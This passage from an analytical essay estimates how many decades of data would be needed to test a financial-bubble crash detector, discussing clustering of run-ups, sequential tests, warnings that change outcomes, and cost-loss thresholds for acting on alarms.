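Greenwood and colleagues found their 40 run-ups in 84 years of data, so a detector that flags half of them would raise an alarm about once every four years. At that rate, collecting 28 alarms would take about 118 years, plus two more to observe the last one's outcome.

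Because the 40 run-ups are clustered, they count as only about 13 to 21 independent cases. If the detector tends to flag all the industries in an episode together, the wait grows in proportion, to roughly 220–360 years.

It would also take longer to show that a detector beats the stricter simple rule, the 125% rule, which is right 76% of the time. If the detector were right 90% of the time, testers would need about 48 alarms to show that it was better. If it raised alarms as often as the 125% rule, about once every four years, collecting that many would take around 190 years, even without clustering.

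### Ways to shorten the wait

The table compares several ways to speed up the test, using the same error rates and ignoring clustering.

| Design | Cases needed | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Count crashes among flagged American run-ups | 28 flagged | 118 years |
| Score probabilities for all American run-ups | 28 in total | 59 years |
| The same, checking after every case | about 20 in total | 42 years |
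| Lower the run-up threshold to 50% | 147 flagged | 147 years |
| Use foreign sectors | 22 flagged | 10 years |

Scoring probabilities halves the wait because the run-ups that the detector did not flag count too. If half of all run-ups have a 75% chance of crashing and the overall rate is 52.5%, the other half must have a 30% chance. Testers can compare these two forecasts with a constant forecast of 52.5% using the logarithmic score, a proper score based on the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Sharper forecasts, such as 90% and 15%, would shorten the wait further if they were accurate. But this tests the forecasts as a whole, so a detector could pass mainly by recognising safe booms, which is less useful to someone who wants reliable alarms.

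Testers can save more time with a sequential test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. They check the evidence after each run-up and stop once it is strong enough for or against the detector. The stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks, so the false positive rate stays at about 5%. If the detector works as its designers say, the test should take about 20 run-ups on average.

Lowering the run-up threshold to 50% gives four times as many cases, but it can lengthen the wait for enough evidence to judge a detector. American industries had 168 run-ups of at least 50%, and only 20% of those crashed. If the detector improves on this rate by the same proportion as before, 29% of the cases it flags will crash, and it takes many more cases to tell 29% from 20% than 75% from 52.5%.

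Flagged run-ups would accumulate fastest in foreign sectors. Greenwood and colleagues found 107 foreign run-ups in about 25 years, so collecting 22 flagged ones would take only ten years. But groups of American run-ups have started about once every five years, and foreign booms often coincide with American ones, so those ten years might contain only two separate episodes. The test would show whether the detector can identify which countries and sectors are most at risk during a boom, but not much about whether it can recognise the next boom.

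The other option is to forecast smaller falls, such as 10% within six months. These are common, but they mostly have nothing to do with bubbles, so a detector could predict them well and still be useless for predicting crashes. Seismologists have the same problem with much better data. Their 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more were enough to compare models in detail. For earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues had only seven events in one test period and six in the other, and the models' scores fluctuated sharply at the start of each period. Schorlemmer and colleagues still list it as an open question whether big earthquakes behave differently from small ones.

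### Warnings that prevent the crash

All these calculations assume that nobody acts on the alarms. Suppose the detector picks out industries with a 75% chance of crashing, but regulators respond to every alarm and prevent a third of the crashes. The recorded crash rate is then 50%, slightly below the historical 52.5%, so the detector fails the test even though its warnings helped prevent crashes.

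An alarm may also cause the crash it predicts, if investors believe it and sell at once. The detector then gets credit for a crash that might not have happened without the alarm.

Testers can solve part of this problem by sealing the forecasts until the two years are over, as Woodard and colleagues did for six months, so that nobody can react to them. But nobody can benefit from them either, and it is hard to justify keeping quiet about a crash that one seriously expects. A sealed test also measures the detector's accuracy when nobody uses it. If the detector passes and thousands of investors start selling whenever it raises an alarm, booms may end sooner or differently, and the test results may no longer apply.

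A better design would be to publish a random half of the alarms and seal the rest. Researchers could then measure the detector's accuracy on the sealed alarms and estimate the effect of publishing a warning by comparing the two halves. This could work for individual companies because there are many of them. For industries, it would double the wait for 28 usable alarms to about 236 years, and a published warning about software shares would probably affect hardware shares too.

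Forecasters can also make their warnings conditional, for example by giving a 60% chance of a crash if lending rules stay the same. Testers then score only the cases where the rules did not change. But governments are most likely to act when the danger looks greatest, so the remaining cases will tend to be milder, and the forecasts will look too pessimistic. Correcting for this requires a model of what would have happened if the government had not acted, which relies on the same kind of untestable assumption that makes bubbles so hard to confirm.

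No study design can evaluate a public warning about a whole national market that the central bank then acts on. There is only one such market, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the warning. Outsiders can check only whether the central bank's action was reasonable given the evidence at the time.

### When does acting pay?

Waiting a century for proof makes no sense if the precaution is cheap. Suppose a precaution costs $C$, a crash would cause a loss $L$, and the precaution would prevent a share $e$ of that loss. If the probability of a crash is $p$, the expected cost of doing nothing is $pL$, and the expected cost of acting is $C + p(1-e)L$. Acting is cheaper when

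$$p>\frac{C}{eL}$$

For example, a bank might pay $1 million for an emergency credit line that would prevent half of a $50 million loss. The line is worth having if the chance of a crash is above 4%. American industries crashed in 14% of all two-year periods, so a bank exposed to a typical industry should have the credit line all the time and doesn't need a detector to decide when to buy it.

Selling out of a booming industry is a much more expensive precaution, because the seller gives up the gains if the boom continues. In the 21 American run-ups that crashed, investors who held on for two years did 53 percentage points worse than Treasury bills, on average. In the 19 that did not crash, they did 37 points better. Selling therefore pays when

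$$53\,p>37\,(1-p)$$

which means when the chance of a crash is above 41%.

The historical crash rate of 52.5% is above this threshold, so selling after every doubling would have paid on average. But with only 13 to 21 independent cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25–30% to 75–80%. The record is too short to show whether selling is a good rule.

The choice of action also changes how much evidence a detector needs. An investor deciding only whether to sell on an alarm needs to show that the crash rate after alarms is above 41%, rather than above 52.5%. If the true rate is 75%, that takes about 12 alarms instead of 28, or 50 years instead of 118, again ignoring clustering. Fifty years is still too long for any investor to wait, but the difference shows that no single standard of proof suits every user.

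A detector is worth using only if it changes what someone does. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the chance of a crash is about 30% after an alarm and 1% otherwise. The detector then helps only people whose precautions become worthwhile at a crash probability between 1% and 30%. Someone whose precaution is worthwhile at 0.5% should take it with or without an alarm, and someone whose precaution is worthwhile only at 41% should not take it even after an alarm.

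The formula minimises the average loss, which suits someone who faces many similar decisions and can survive any one of them. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows that people who mainly fear very large losses should accept more false alarms. In one example, the event happens once in 30 forecasts and a precaution costs a tenth of the loss. A false positive rate of 8% gave the lowest average loss there, but a rate of 23% gave the best protection against very large total losses. A fund that one crash could ruin therefore has good reason to act earlier than it would by following the formula.

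An institution that needs people to act on its warnings may have to wait for stronger evidence before issuing one. Roulston and Smith (2004) studied weather warnings and found that if false alarms make people stop responding, forecasters should warn only when the probability is above the ratio of cost to loss. A central bank that announced a bubble every few years would soon have this problem, although it could still take precautions at a lower probability without announcing them.

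Users should set the alarm threshold based on their costs before the test begins. According to *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, researchers commonly state the policymaker's preferences first but then choose the threshold that would have worked best on past crises, so the threshold is fitted in-sample.

The costs for governments are in dispute. In a presentation on the website of the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office, Greenwood calls it an open debate how high the probability of a crisis should get before policymakers step in. The banking-crisis study by Greenwood and colleagues suggests that governments would have time to act. No country in the business red zone had a severe recession, with output shrinking by about 2% or more in a year, within the first year after the signal, but 40% had one within four years. A measure that takes a year to work,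 such as making banks raise more capital, could still help, and the authorities could begin with low-cost measures while they waited for better evidence.
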